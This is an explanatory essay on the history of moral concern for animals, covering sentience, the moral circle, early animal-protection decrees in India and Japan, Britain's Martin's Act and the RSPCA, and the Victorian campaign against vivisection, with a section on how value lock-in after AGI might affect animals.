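# The history of moral concern for animals and what it suggests about their treatment after AGI

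## What counts as treating animals better, and why look to history?

Moral concern for animals is concern for what happens to an animal for its own sake, not only because somebody owns it or because cruelty upsets onlookers. Philosophers have argued over it since antiquity, but most of its political history falls within the last two hundred years. In that period many countries made cruelty to animals a crime, governments began to license laboratories that experiment on living animals, and large numbers of people came to say that animals matter. Farming also became an industry. The world now has about 8 billion people and, according to *Moral circle expansion* (Anthis and Paez, 2021), over 100 billion domestic animals, most of them chickens and fishes in the food industry.

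Whether all this amounts to better treatment depends on what "better" means. One person may judge by the laws and another by the number of hens in cages, so they can agree on every fact and still reach different conclusions. The question now also matters for predicting how people are likely to treat animals if artificial intelligence gives them far more power over the world. Their behaviour so far is one of the few sources of evidence.

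### Sentience and speciesism

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. Birch, Browning and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the evidence of sentience in cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans*, include hunger, warmth, joy, comfort and excitement among these feelings, as well as pain. A sentient animal need not be able to reason, reflect on its own experiences, or know that other animals have any. Some writers use the word more broadly, for the capacity to have any conscious experience, including experience that feels neither good nor bad, but animal ethics and animal law usually use the narrower sense.

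Anthis and Paez argue for making sentience the test of who counts. When people decide what to do, one reason for or against a choice is how it might benefit or harm others. A being with feelings can be better or worse off, so the effects on it are among those reasons. The argument leaves open how much each being counts, and whether some things without feelings count too. Immanuel Kant instead drew the line at rational beings and classed animals as things. The standard reply is that infants and people in comas don't reason either, and hardly anyone thinks they are things.

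Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight solely because of its species. Richard Ryder coined the word in 1970 as a parallel to racism, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it widely known. Another philosopher, Oscar Horta, defines it as discrimination against those who do not belong to a certain species. Under the first definition, a vet with one dose of painkiller isn't being speciesist if she gives it to a horse rather than a hen because the horse's injury hurts more. She would be if both injuries hurt equally and she chose the horse only because the other animal was a hen.

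### The moral circle, and what the picture hides

The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person or society counts for their own sake. The historian W. E. H. Lecky wrote in 1869 of a circle of benevolent feeling that takes in more individuals over time, and Singer popularised the image in 1981. Anthis and Paez define expansion of the circle as a community giving more consideration than it did before to beings it had given less than full consideration. A circle can expand in this sense whether or not the change is good.

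The moral circle is a handy picture, but it can describe either what people believe or what they do, and the two can differ. Kant thought that a man who shoots his dog because it is too old to work does no wrong to the dog, but damages his own humanity. A follower of Kant might therefore treat a dog very kindly without believing that it belongs in his moral circle. Many other people include animals in their beliefs but not in their actions. Anthis and Paez cite a survey in which about 87 per cent of American adults agreed that farmed animals feel pain and discomfort roughly as humans do. Yet around 99 per cent of the country's farmed animals live on factory farms, which keep animals indoors at high density and choose breeds, feed and housing to lower cost. The survey is only a partial guide even to attitudes, because someone can agree that a pig feels pain without agreeing that its pain matters.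 Anthis and Paez call the circle of professed beliefs "self-reported" and the circle that people's choices imply "choice-based", and they think that the first has been widening in some societies while the second has narrowed.

Individuals and societies can also each have a moral circle, and it isn't obvious how to work out a society's circle from those of its members. If nine people in ten cared mildly about hens and the tenth owned all the hens, the average attitude would be a poor guide to how the hens were treated. Laws, markets and the opinions of a few powerful people may matter more than the typical view.

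Inclusion also comes in degrees. The Moral Expansiveness Scale, a questionnaire developed by psychologists, measures how much concern people have for different beings. Anthis and Paez report this rough order, from most concern to least: family and friends, a series of human groups, animals that people regard as highly sentient, the environment, less sentient animals, plants, and villains. The order has no cutoff that separates included beings from excluded ones.

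Whether the moral circle has grown can depend on whether we count groups or individuals. Anthis and Paez give the example of a society that stops caring about one group of 1,000 individuals and starts caring about two groups of 100 each. Its circle then includes one more group but 800 fewer individuals.

Sincere concern for animals can still fail to help them. Suppose a woman cares about hens and believes that any life, even in a crowded cage, is better for a hen than never having existed. Philosophers call this argument the logic of the larder. She will welcome every new egg factory as good for hens. Hens are inside her moral circle on most definitions of it, but if she is wrong about what is good for them, widening the circle until everyone felt as she does would make things worse. Part of her error may be ignorance of what cages are like, which a visit could correct. The rest is a view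 about the value of existing, which more facts about hens might never change.

### Four yardsticks

"The circle expanded" can mean many things, so it helps to ask four narrower questions: what people say about animals, what the law forbids, how an individual animal lives, and how many animals live that way.

People's stated views are the easiest measure to collect, at least for the decades in which pollsters have asked about them. For earlier periods we have sermons, pamphlets and speeches in parliament, which over-represent people who had strong opinions and the means to print them. The main weakness of this measure is that people can say animals matter without giving anything up. It still has some value, because people's stated views affect which laws they will tolerate.

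Historians can say in which year a country passed an anti-cruelty law, which punishes causing animals suffering that a court judges unnecessary or unjustified. But even a strict law may change very little on farms. The legislature can add a customary-practice exemption, which places whatever is normal in an industry outside the law, and prosecutors can choose not to enforce the law.

How one animal lives is closer to what most people care about, but judging it requires a view of what makes an animal's life go well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* describes the main candidates. Hedonists hold that only pleasant and unpleasant feelings count. Some accept the odd-sounding consequence that engineering animals to feel no pain could fix factory farming. Other philosophers say that a life goes well when the animal gets what it prefers. But an animal's preferences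 can be bad for it. A dog with an abusive owner may want above all to please him, and humans have bred dogs for docility for thousands of years. One response is to count only the preferences that an animal would form freely and with full information. Several philosophers doubt that animals form preferences that way. If they are right, someone has to decide on the animal's behalf.

Martha Nussbaum instead offers a list of goods, including bodily health, play, affiliation and control over one's environment. Such lists need some justification, and what is natural for a species is a weak one, since stags naturally fight and can be injured or killed doing so. These disagreements matter in practice in some cases. A hedonist could see nothing wrong with a comfortable, painless cage, while Nussbaum would object to the confinement itself. But under all of these theories, a chicken bred to be so heavy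 that it collapses under its own weight is badly off, and much of the history concerns animals in similar condition.

When people judge whether animals are treated better, the measure they most often leave out is the number of animals, and including it can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a country keeps 1 million hens and each suffers 10 units of harm a year, for a total of 10 million units. A reform then halves the harm to 5 units per hen, but over the same years people start eating far more eggs and the flock grows to 10 million. Each hen is treated much better, yet total harm has risen fivefold to 50 million units. To hold the total steady, the reform would have had to cut the harm per hen by 90%.

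People in this imaginary country may well speak more kindly of hens than they used to, and the law has become stricter. There has been progress by three of the four measures, but a growing catastrophe by the fourth.

Nobody can measure harm in units like these, and the sum rests on assumptions that people reject. It also leaves out whatever is good in a hen's life. If the reformed hens have lives worth living on balance, then more hens could mean more good, and the woman who welcomed the egg factories may be partly right. The philosopher Tom Regan would have objected that animals have rights, that people violate those rights whenever they treat an animal as a mere resource, and that lowering the average suffering does not make the violation acceptable. The sum is also unreliable when the mix of species changes, because a unit of harm to a cow may have little in common with a unit of harm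 to a carp. The numbers are still relevant, but the total depends on somebody's judgement about what each life is like.

### Human values, now and on reflection

The newer question is about a future shaped by human values, meaning one in which what happens depends on what people want, rather than one in which, say, an AI system with unrelated aims has taken control. "Human values" is also ambiguous. Present values are what people value now, including both a dislike of cruelty and a taste for cheap chicken. Idealised values are what people would value if they knew more and had reflected longer. The two might differ widely over animals. Someone who eats factory-farmed pork every day might conclude, after years of study and thought, that it had been a terrible mistake, or that it was fine. The historical record is fairly direct evidence about the values people have actually had, but only indirect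 evidence about idealised values, because nobody has ever observed a society that has finished reflecting.

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, but definitions vary. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, while OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticizes both definitions, arguing among other things that human cognition isn't general. People also disagree about whether AGI already exists. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026)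 replies that no generally accepted test exists, and Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, observes that machines reached AGI several years ago by some older definitions. The exact date probably matters less for animals than what people do with such systems.

### Why the past is worth consulting, and how far

People might use advanced AI to make their values last. Value lock-in is a state in which society's governing values become very hard to change. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) adopts a more exact definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Before a global lock-in, powerful actors might end up with any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. Until now, rulers' hold on values has been limited because they die and their successors grow up with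 their own ideas. Forethought argues that advanced AI could remove both limits. A government could give an AI system the goal of enforcing a constitution, store copies of the system in several places, and periodically reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted. People could also choose the preferences of the beings that come after them. If values were locked in while most people thought of chickens as food, that attitude might determine how animals are treated for an extremely long time.

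So it matters what human values towards animals are like and how they change, and history is the obvious place to look, since people have held nearly absolute power over other sentient beings for centuries. But there is only one history to study, and countries have copied one another's statutes and farming methods, so they are hardly independent trials. The direction of the trend also depends on where one starts. Some Roman philosophers included all animals in their discussions of natural rights, as Anthis and Paez note, but many later thinkers left them out. Causes are hard to separate too, because moral opinion, wealth and technology changed together. Historians have argued over whether Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807 for moral or economic reasons. Anthis and Paez think the evidence favours the moral explanation, partly because the trade was still highly profitable, but few episodes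 in the history of animals have been studied nearly as much.

The future may also differ from the past in ways that matter here. Forethought compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot. If that is right, we could infer little about the final outcome from two centuries of change. Past trends are therefore weak evidence about the future, whether they show the treatment of animals improving or worsening. Knowing why a particular law passed or a particular industry grew is more useful, because we can then ask whether the same causes would still operate when people have much better technology and much less need of animals.

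## How did cruelty to animals become a crime?

Britain's Martin's Act of 1822 has a good claim to have started a continuous legal tradition, which spread to much of the world. Rulers in Asia had protected animals by decree many centuries earlier, although a UK Parliament motion signed by ten MPs in 2022 celebrated the Act as the world's first animal welfare law. One set of the Asian decrees barely outlived the man who issued it.

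### Ashoka and the Dog Shogun

Jains and Buddhists in India have taught non-injury to living things for well over two thousand years. Strict Jain monks sweep the ground ahead of them to avoid crushing insects. The emperor Ashoka, who ruled most of the subcontinent in the third century BC, tried to make non-injury state policy and had his edicts carved on rocks and pillars. According to one edict, translated by Dhammika in *The Edicts of King Ashoka* (1993), the royal kitchens used to kill hundreds of thousands of animals a day for curry and now killed two peacocks and an occasional deer. Another edict protects parrots, bats, queen ants, tortoises, porcupines and "all four-footed creatures that are neither useful nor edible", a phrase that leaves out most of the animals people had a reason to hurt.

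Among farm animals, Ashoka protected pregnant and nursing goats, ewes and sows, and he forbade the castration of bulls on certain holy days. He later concluded that regulation had achieved little and persuasion much more, though he was not a neutral judge of his own persuasiveness. Dhammika notes that nobody knows how well the reforms worked or how long they lasted.

Japan's Laws of Compassion are much better documented. Tokugawa Tsunayoshi, shogun from 1680 to 1709, banned harming dogs, nearly ended falconry and made killing a dog punishable by death. After a dog killed a duck belonging to one of the shogun's vets, the vet crucified the dog on his neighbour's fence, and the court ordered the vet to commit suicide. The laws are traditionally attributed to superstition. Tsunayoshi was born in the Year of the Dog, and a priest supposedly told him that protecting dogs would bring him an heir.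 EBSCO's *Tokugawa Tsunayoshi* still connects the laws to his birth year. But the historian Beatrice Bodart-Bailey, in *The Dog Shogun* (2006), traces the story to an anonymous satire and points out that the priest's detailed diary never mentions the laws.

Her own explanation is more mundane. Samurai mansions in Edo, now Tokyo, kept fierce dogs by the hundred and let unwanted ones loose in the streets, where they attacked commoners. Tsunayoshi wanted a less violent city, so he told people to feed the strays instead of killing them. But officials might treat anyone who fed a stray as its owner, so people stopped feeding them. By 1697 the government was keeping about 40,000 dogs in pounds (EBSCO gives a much higher figure), largely at the expense of the great lords.

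The laws were probably enforced less harshly than their reputation suggests. One scholar of the time wrote that they had ruined hundreds of thousands of lives, but Bodart-Bailey finds only sixteen dog cases in Edo in 1687. Most involved carts that had run over dogs, and the authorities pardoned most of the offenders. The samurai still hated the laws, and the Japan Times' *Dog Shogun* (2020) attributes much of Tsunayoshi's bad reputation to their resentment at losing the privilege of killing and bullying for sport. When Tsunayoshi died in 1709, his nephew immediately repealed most of the laws, and a later shogun revived falconry.

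Ashoka and Tsunayoshi both drew on Buddhism, so they didn't come to their concern for animals wholly independently of each other. But neither owed anything to the European arguments that led to Martin's Act.

### A wrong to the owner, to society or to the animal?

A law against maiming horses may be meant to protect their owners, to keep offenders and onlookers from becoming callous, or to protect the horses themselves, and its wording often shows which. *The Development of Anti-Cruelty Laws During the 1800s* (Favre and Tsang, 1993) describes an early Vermont statute that made maiming another person's horse, sheep or pig punishable by up to five years in prison but did not apply to owners who maimed their own. The legislature was protecting property rather than trying to spare animals pain.

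*An Act to prevent the cruel treatment of Horses*, passed by the Nova Scotia General Assembly in 1825, punished people who cruelly hurt horses, sheep or cattle that they owned or had charge of, so it can't have been meant to protect owners. The Puritan colony of Massachusetts had already forbidden "tyranny or cruelty" towards any animal usually kept for human use in its legal code of 1641, with no exception for the owner. A companion clause allowed drovers to stop and rest tired cattle on open land.

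Even a law that binds owners may not be for the animal's sake, because its makers may want to improve people. Kelch (2013), in *A Short History of (Mostly) Western Animal Law*, finds mainly economic and religious motives behind ancient and medieval animal laws, with "social engineering" becoming a motive during the Renaissance and Enlightenment. Tsunayoshi's orders, too, told officials that he wanted people to become benevolent.

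Kant's remark about the man who shoots his old dog is part of the best-known argument of this kind. Kant thought that animals resemble people in some ways, so a man who torments them dulls the sympathy he needs for people. His duty not to torment them is therefore a duty to himself and to other people. In practice Kant asked for a good deal, including quick slaughter, no work beyond an animal's strength and no agonising experiments for mere curiosity. The argument is weak because it depends heavily on a claim about psychology. If beating horses made men gentler with their children, it would give them a reason to beat horses.

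Humphry Primatt, an Anglican clergyman, argued that cruelty to animals is wrong because of the pain they feel. In *The Duty of Mercy and the Sin of Cruelty to Brute Animals* (1776), he told readers to treat any creature as they would wish to be treated in its condition, and not to let profit, custom or fear of ridicule excuse them. Jeremy Bentham reached a similar conclusion without relying on theology. In a footnote to a book on law and morals published in 1789, he complained that jurists had neglected animals' interests and so reduced animals to things. He also pointed out that a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby, a comparison that is now the standard reply to Kant. For Bentham, the question was "not, Can they reason? nor, Can they talk? but, Can they suffer?"

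The same footnote defends eating meat. Bentham thought that animals don't dread the future as people do, and that a butcher usually gives them a quicker death than nature would. Campaigners quote him more often than any other philosopher, but he did not object to slaughter itself, and the laws that followed did not ban it.

Those laws seldom made clear whether they were meant to protect human morals or the animals themselves. Several American states put their cruelty provisions in a chapter on offences against "chastity, decency and morality", which suggests a concern with human conduct. Favre and Tsang quote one judge who said that such laws existed to stop the human heart from hardening, and another who spoke of the rights of all animals. In most cases the reason made no difference, because a carter who flogged his horse in the street was guilty either way.

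### Martin's Act

Parliament rejected bills against bull-baiting in 1800 and 1802. In 1809 Thomas Erskine, a former Lord Chancellor, proposed a wider bill against cruelty to working animals. Erskine accepted that animals exist for human use but argued that this did not permit people to abuse them. The Lords passed the bill, but the Commons rejected it.

William Windham, the bill's main opponent, reasonably asked whether the law should punish the coachman, the owner or the passenger if a coachman beats a horse because his passenger is in a hurry. Windham also said that the bill would harass "the lower orders" while leaving the sports of the rich alone. He was right about that, but he had also defended bull-baiting, so his sympathy for poor men accused of cruelty, even if sincere, suited a position he already held.

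Richard Martin, an Irish MP, tried again in 1821. When an alderman proposed protecting donkeys too, *The Times* couldn't report the rest of the speech because of the laughter. The bill passed the Commons but failed in the Lords. Martin, who took ridicule well and seems to have used it to disarm opponents, brought the bill back the next year, and it received royal assent on 22 July 1822.

The UK Parliament's *An Act to Prevent the Cruel and Improper Treatment of Cattle* made it an offence for anyone, including the animal's owner, to "wantonly and cruelly beat, abuse, or ill-treat" a horse, mule, ass, cow, ox, sheep or "other cattle". The fine ran from ten shillings to five pounds. A magistrate could imprison offenders only if they didn't pay, for up to three months, so anyone who could afford the fine could avoid prison.

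Anyone could bring a case by swearing a complaint before a magistrate. This mattered because England had no public prosecutor, and an owner who beat his own horse was unlikely to report it. But the prosecution had to begin within ten days, and a magistrate who found a complaint frivolous could make the complainant pay the accused up to twenty shillings. A passer-by who reported a beating therefore gave up time and risked money.

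The list of animals also left out dogs and cats. It did not name bulls either, and bull-baiting went on for years, as the historian Hilda Kean (2022) observes in *Martin's Act agreed July 1822*.

### Finding someone to prosecute

On 16 June 1824 a group of clergymen, lawyers and MPs met in a London coffee house and founded the Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals. Martin and William Wilberforce, the campaigner against the slave trade, were both there. The society's first secretary, the clergyman Arthur Broome, had already been taking offenders to court himself, and he used his own money to pay an inspector to watch Smithfield, the London livestock market. The society brought 63 people to court in its first year. Then it ran out of money, and Broome went to prison because he had guaranteed its debts.

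The society survived, although its members disagreed for years about whether it was respectable to pay people to look for offenders. It settled on a permanent salaried inspector in 1838, and in 1840 Queen Victoria allowed it to add "Royal" to its name, making it the RSPCA.

By then it had also helped to change the law. Joseph Pease, a Quaker MP on its committee, introduced the bill that became the UK Parliament's *Cruelty to Animals Act* of 1835. The Act extended protection to bulls, dogs and other domestic animals and outlawed keeping a place for baiting or fighting animals, though dogfights and cockfights continued illegally. An Act of 1849 made overdriving an offence and covered anyone who caused or procured the cruelty, which partly answered Windham's question about the owner and the passenger. Parliament dealt with animal experiments in a separate Act in 1876. The Protection of Animals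 Act of 1911 then consolidated much of the law around the idea of "unnecessary suffering", which an owner could cause by neglect as well as by violence. It protected domestic and captive animals, but not most wild animals.

American law developed along similar lines. In 1821, a year before Martin's Act, Maine made it an offence to beat horses or cattle cruelly, but Favre and Tsang find no sign that anyone organised to enforce the law. New York's law of 1829 forbade people to beat or torture even their own horses, cattle and sheep. Legislators often overlooked dogs. Under a Minnesota law against killing another person's "beasts", a court acquitted a man who had shot a dog, reasoning that dogs had no value in law and so couldn't be beasts.

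Henry Bergh, a well-connected New Yorker who had seen the RSPCA at work, understood that a cruelty law needed someone to prosecute offenders. In 1866 he persuaded the state legislature to charter the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals and to strengthen the old law. The law still required proof of malice, which was hard to show if a driver was only trying to get his cart to move. A new Act in 1867 dropped that requirement, covered "any living creature", and allowed the society's agents to make arrests. The society also kept the fines. But when Bergh had a ship's captain arrested for carrying live turtles on their backs with their flippers pierced, the court acquitted the captain because it doubted that turtles could suffer. Other states still copied the model, and *Enforcing Sympathy* counts 334 active humane associations in the United States by 1908, 289 of which worked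 for animals.

### Why carters came before fox hunters

Historians disagree about why this happened when it did. Keith Thomas, in *Man and the Natural World* (1983), points to the growth of towns and the spread of pet-keeping. Townspeople depended less directly on animals for a living, which made it easier to feel tender toward them, and pet owners learned that an animal could have a character. The growth of towns fits the early laws fairly well, if the important difference was that townspeople didn't make money from the animals. Londoners still lived among animals, since horses filled the streets and drovers brought cattle through the city to market. Pet-keeping fits less well. If affection for pets had been the main force behind legislation, we would expect Parliament to have protected dogs first, but it protected sheep thirteen years before dogs.

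Religious reformers did much of the work. Primatt and Broome were clergymen, Wilberforce was an Evangelical and Pease was a Quaker. In 1832 the SPCA declared that it rested entirely on Christian principles. But England had been Christian for centuries without passing a law against cruelty to animals. When a vicar named James Granger preached against cruelty in 1772, his congregations were disgusted, and some took the sermon as a sign that he was going mad. Christianity alone therefore doesn't explain why some Christians began to read their duties differently, and Bentham's example suggests that religion wasn't the only route to opposing cruelty.

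Other historians emphasise class. Harriet Ritvo, in *The Animal Estate* (1987), shows how readily reformers treated cruelty as a vice of the poor. The chairman of the SPCA's founding meeting said the society should teach the "lower orders" to think and act like their superiors. James Turner's *Reckoning with the Beast* (1980) connects the movement to a growing horror of pain among the middle classes, and suggests that animals gave them an outlet for compassion without challenging the industrial order.

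The order in which Parliament acted supports the class explanation. Carters and drovers came under the law in 1822 and bull-baiters in 1835, but Parliament didn't ban hunting foxes with hounds in England and Wales until the Hunting Act 2004. It's hard to see how a difference in the animals' suffering could justify the 169 years between the last two laws. Lewis Gompertz, the SPCA's second secretary, also opposed hunting, and his colleagues found him too radical. He resigned in 1832.

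The delay may have had other causes. Hunts on private land were seen mostly by the people taking part, whereas cruelty in the street had bystanders. Foxes were also wild, and farmers regarded them as pests. Cockfighting is evidence against explaining the delay by class alone, because it had rich patrons and Parliament still banned it.

Still, both Houses of Parliament included men who hunted but no carters, so a bill against hunting would probably have failed however sincerely its sponsors cared about foxes. Class therefore seems to better explain which laws passed than why anyone proposed them. The Japanese case is consistent with this, because Tsunayoshi restricted the sports of the ruling class, and his laws depended on his being alive to enforce them.

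## What did the Victorian campaign against vivisection achieve?

Britain's early cruelty laws applied mostly to carters, drovers and men who staged animal fights. The Cruelty to Animals Act of 1876 was the first to supervise how educated people used animals, as Holmes and Friese (2020) point out in *Making the anaesthetised animal into a boundary object*. It was also the world's first law regulating experiments on living animals, or vivisection. Campaigners had asked for a law, but many came to call this one the Vivisector's Charter. It stayed in force until 1986, and by 1970 British laboratories were reporting more than five million experiments a year under it.

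### The handbook and the dogs at Norwich

In the early 1870s hardly anyone in Britain experimented on animals for a living. John Burdon Sanderson, a leading physiologist (a scientist who studies how living bodies work), put the number of experimental physiologists in the country at about fifteen. France and Germany were well ahead in the field, and British doctors liked to think of vivisection as a foreign vice. In the 1820s Richard Martin had denounced the French physiologist François Magendie in Parliament for his demonstrations in London. The anatomist Charles Bell replied that British science didn't rely on such methods, although he had himself cut into a living donkey's spinal nerves.

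In 1873 Burdon Sanderson and three colleagues published a *Handbook for the Physiological Laboratory*. Hamilton's *On the Cruelty to Animals Act, 15 August 1876* describes how much alarm it caused. Burdon Sanderson wrote in the introduction that the book was for beginners, but it never told them to use anaesthetics. He later explained that he and his colleagues had taken anaesthetics for granted. They may well have done, since Britain's main scientific association had discussed a code in 1871 calling for anaesthesia whenever possible, but a beginner working alone from the book would not have known that anaesthetics were assumed.

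The next summer a French doctor, Eugène Magnan, injected alcohol and absinthe into two dogs at a British Medical Association meeting in Norwich, to show that this could bring on epilepsy. Some of the doctors watching tried to stop him, and the president of the Royal College of Surgeons in Ireland cut one dog loose and called the magistrates. The RSPCA prosecuted the local doctors who had arranged the demonstration. The court acquitted them for lack of proof that they had taken part, but refused to award them legal costs.

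Frances Power Cobbe, a writer who became the leader of the movement, saw that the existing law could not reach laboratories. In January 1875 she asked the RSPCA to take up the cause, with more than 600 signatures, including Tennyson's and Browning's. The society did not want to lose its medical supporters, and its president disowned her petition in *The Times*, so she helped to found a separate organisation, the Victoria Street Society. The campaign's best evidence came from George Hoggan, a doctor who had worked for four months in the Paris laboratory of Claude Bernard, the most famous physiologist in Europe. In February Hoggan wrote to a newspaper that anaesthetics there did more to reassure the public than to relieve the animals' pain.

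### Two bills and a Royal Commission

In May 1875 Parliament received two rival bills within eight days. Lord Henniker introduced the first at Cobbe's request. It would have confined all vivisection to registered premises open to inspection, and required anaesthetics unless the experimenter held a personal licence from the Home Secretary. Lyon Playfair introduced the second on behalf of the scientists. It would have required licences only for painful experiments, and let researchers judge which experiments were painful.

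Charles Darwin was behind the second bill, as Boddice (2021) shows in *Darwin's Compromise*. Darwin disliked needless suffering, but he feared that an unscientific Parliament would pass a law that put an end to British physiology. His friend Thomas Huxley agreed to help, partly as a matter of justice and partly to weaken their opponents' campaign. The plan went wrong when Playfair's amendments threatened to outlaw the demonstrations that Huxley and others used in teaching. Burdon Sanderson withdrew his support, both bills lapsed, and the government appointed a Royal Commission.

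The commissioners heard 53 witnesses. They included Huxley and one firm opponent of vivisection, the editor Richard Holt Hutton. George Jesse, who wanted total abolition, told them that no gain in knowledge could excuse torture. John Simon, a senior government medical officer, protested that a licensing system would treat physiologists like "publicans and prostitutes". Hoggan proposed a public gallery in every laboratory. An Edinburgh professor said this would make Britain the laughing stock of scientific Europe.

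The most damaging witness was Emanuel Klein, a scientist who co-wrote the handbook. He said he had no regard for the animals' suffering and used anaesthetics only to keep them quiet. Huxley privately called him an "unmitigated cynical brute". The historian Richard French thinks the commission would not have recommended any regulation without Klein's evidence. This seems plausible, because the usual argument against a law was that gentlemen could regulate themselves.

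Anaesthesia gave the commissioners a compromise. If an unconscious animal felt nothing, scientists could experiment on it without being cruel. Holmes and Friese note that this compromise reduced an animal's interests to the avoidance of pain, so killing it before it woke counted as a kindness.

The government's bill of May 1876 went further than the commissioners had. It banned experiments on dogs and cats and allowed only research with a medical use. Doctors organised against it, and a petition from three thousand of them helped persuade the Home Secretary to weaken it. The Act became law on 15 August.

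### The Act, clause by clause

The law that the UK Parliament passed banned experiments "calculated to give pain", meaning likely to give pain, on living vertebrates except under its restrictions. The experimenter needed a licence from the Home Secretary. The purpose had to be a new discovery, either in physiology or in knowledge useful for saving life or relieving suffering, so research into how bodies work didn't need a medical use. The animal had to be under an anaesthetic throughout, and if it was seriously injured or likely to wake in pain, the experimenter had to kill it before the anaesthetic wore off. The Act forbade experiments to illustrate lectures or to practise surgical skill.

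Certificates allowed exceptions to most of these rules. A researcher with the right certificate could work without anaesthetics, let the animal wake up, operate in front of students, or repeat an earlier experiment to test its result. Each certificate had to state that the work couldn't be done otherwise. The only purpose no certificate covered was practising surgical skill.

Other clauses dealt with particular drugs and species:

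- Curare, a poison that paralyses an animal without reliably stopping it from feeling, did not count as an anaesthetic. Researchers could still use it alongside one.
- To experiment on a dog or cat without anaesthetics, a researcher needed an extra certificate stating that no other kind of animal would do.
- Horses, asses and mules had stronger protection, because any painful experiment on them required such a certificate, even under anaesthesia.
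- Public exhibitions of painful experiments were illegal, and advertising one carried a fine of up to a pound.

A first offence carried a fine of up to £50, ten times the maximum under Martin's Act. Repeat offenders risked £100 or three months in prison.

The weak points were in the administration. The president of a scientific or medical body had to sign each application, usually with a professor of a medical subject. These men also gave the certificates, so the profession granted its own exceptions, although the Home Secretary could disallow them. Any passer-by could bring a case under Martin's Act, but nobody could prosecute a licensed researcher without the Home Secretary's written consent.

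### How researchers came to help run the law

In 1881 the physiologist David Ferrier defended his theory of the brain at a medical congress in London, and his audience then inspected two monkeys with parts of their brains removed. Cobbe compared press reports with the Home Office's records and concluded that Ferrier lacked the right licence, so her society prosecuted him. But a colleague, Gerald Yeo, had done the operations under his own licence, and the court quickly dismissed the case.

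The prosecution frightened scientists into organising. In 1882 they founded the Association for the Advancement of Medicine by Research. By the following year it was privately reviewing licence applications and advising the Home Secretary which to grant, an arrangement campaigners complained about for thirty years.

Holmes and Friese (2023), in *Figuring the ‘cynical scientist’ in British animal science*, report that only three inspectors covered the entire country at first, and that they had to stay on friendly terms with scientists to get into their laboratories. Enforcement therefore depended heavily on researchers' own written accounts of their experiments.

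### Counting the experiments

The Home Office published yearly totals of experiments, which are easy to misread. As a minister explained in Hansard (1971), each animal counted as one experiment, so a test on twenty mice was recorded as twenty experiments. Officials also took "pain" to include disease, discomfort and any disturbance of normal health.

The count of experiments "without anaesthetics" caused the most trouble. *What We Owe to Experiments on Animals* (Paget, 1904) reprinted an inspector's report that explains the count. If a researcher injected a mouse with diphtheria toxin, the experiment lasted until the mouse recovered or died, which might take weeks. Nobody could keep the mouse unconscious that long, so the researcher needed the certificate for work without anaesthetics, even though the injection was only a pinprick. According to the inspector, no certificate allowed any cutting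 without anaesthetics beyond opening a vein near the skin.

So anyone who read the column as a count of animals operated on while conscious was badly mistaken. But Stephen Paget, a professional campaigner for research, was also too reassuring. Some of these animals had tuberculosis or died of poisoning. The inspector wrote that the animals generally seemed well until shortly before death, but he and one colleague inspected all the laboratories in England and Scotland, so they can't have watched many animals die.

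*Experiments on Living Animals* and *Vivisection*, two articles in the medical press, give the 1909 and 1920 summaries of later returns.

 The table sets them beside the figures for 1902 and 1970. The rows for 1902 and 1908 cover England and Scotland only.

| Year | With anaesthetics | Without anaesthetics | Total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1902 | 2,130 | 12,776 | 14,906 | Paget |
| 1908 | 2,851 | 85,783 | 88,634 | *Experiments on Living Animals* |
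| 1919 | 4,459 | 58,228 | 62,687 | *Vivisection* |
| 1970 | not given | not given | about 5.65 million | Hansard |

Most of the early growth came from bacteriology, which barely existed when Parliament passed the Act. One new charity, the Imperial Cancer Research Fund, was performing 8,600 experiments a year by 1906. In 1919 public health authorities carried out more than 24,000 experiments, and testing sera, vaccines and drugs accounted for over 25,000 more. The Home Office began counting many such routine tests only in 1901, so comparisons with the nineteenth century exaggerate the rise.

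By 1970 mice made up about 70 per cent of the total, and cats and dogs together only half a per cent. That was still roughly 28,000 animals, nearly twice the number of experiments on all species in 1902.

The Home Office's *Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals Great Britain 2004* (2005) reports that the yearly total fell significantly from 1976. In 1987 officials began counting "procedures" instead of "experiments" under a new Act with wider coverage. Even so, a minister reported in Hansard (1991) that the 1990 figure was 30 per cent below that of 1980. The new Act can't have started the fall, which began a decade earlier.

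### The brown dog and the movement's decline

In 1903 two women who had attended physiology classes in London, Louise Lind-af-Hageby and Leisa Schartau, published *The Shambles of Science*. They wrote that William Bayliss of University College had operated on a brown terrier that already had an unhealed wound. If they were right, someone had broken the rule that an injured animal be killed before it woke. In a chapter called "Fun", they wrote that people had laughed and joked during the demonstration. Bayliss sued a campaigner who had read from the book in public, and won.

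Supporters responded in 1906 by putting up a drinking fountain and statue in Battersea, a working-class part of London. The inscription was in memory of the terrier and of 232 other dogs vivisected at University College in 1902. Medical students rioted against the statue and fought the trade unionists and suffragettes who defended it. In 1910 a new council removed it before dawn.

A second Royal Commission sat from 1906 to 1912 and left the system largely as it was, except that an official committee took over advising on licences. Bates (2017), in *The Research Defence Society*, dismisses the commission's report as a foregone conclusion. He plainly sides with the campaigners, but he documents their opponents' methods well. Physiologists founded the Research Defence Society in 1908 to defend animal research. It persuaded railway bookstalls to drop anti-vivisection pamphlets and arranged for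 MPs to block hostile bills by filibustering.

A bill to ban experiments on dogs was the clearest test of the campaign's strength. Over 400,000 people signed a petition for it in 1906, and a million did so in the 1920s. MPs reintroduced it repeatedly. In 1913 a committee voted by thirteen to twelve to allow experiments under anaesthesia, which defeated the bill's purpose, and in 1919 the government ordered its MPs to vote the bill down. In the mid-1920s University College used 1,147 dogs in two years, about two and a half times the yearly number given on the statue.

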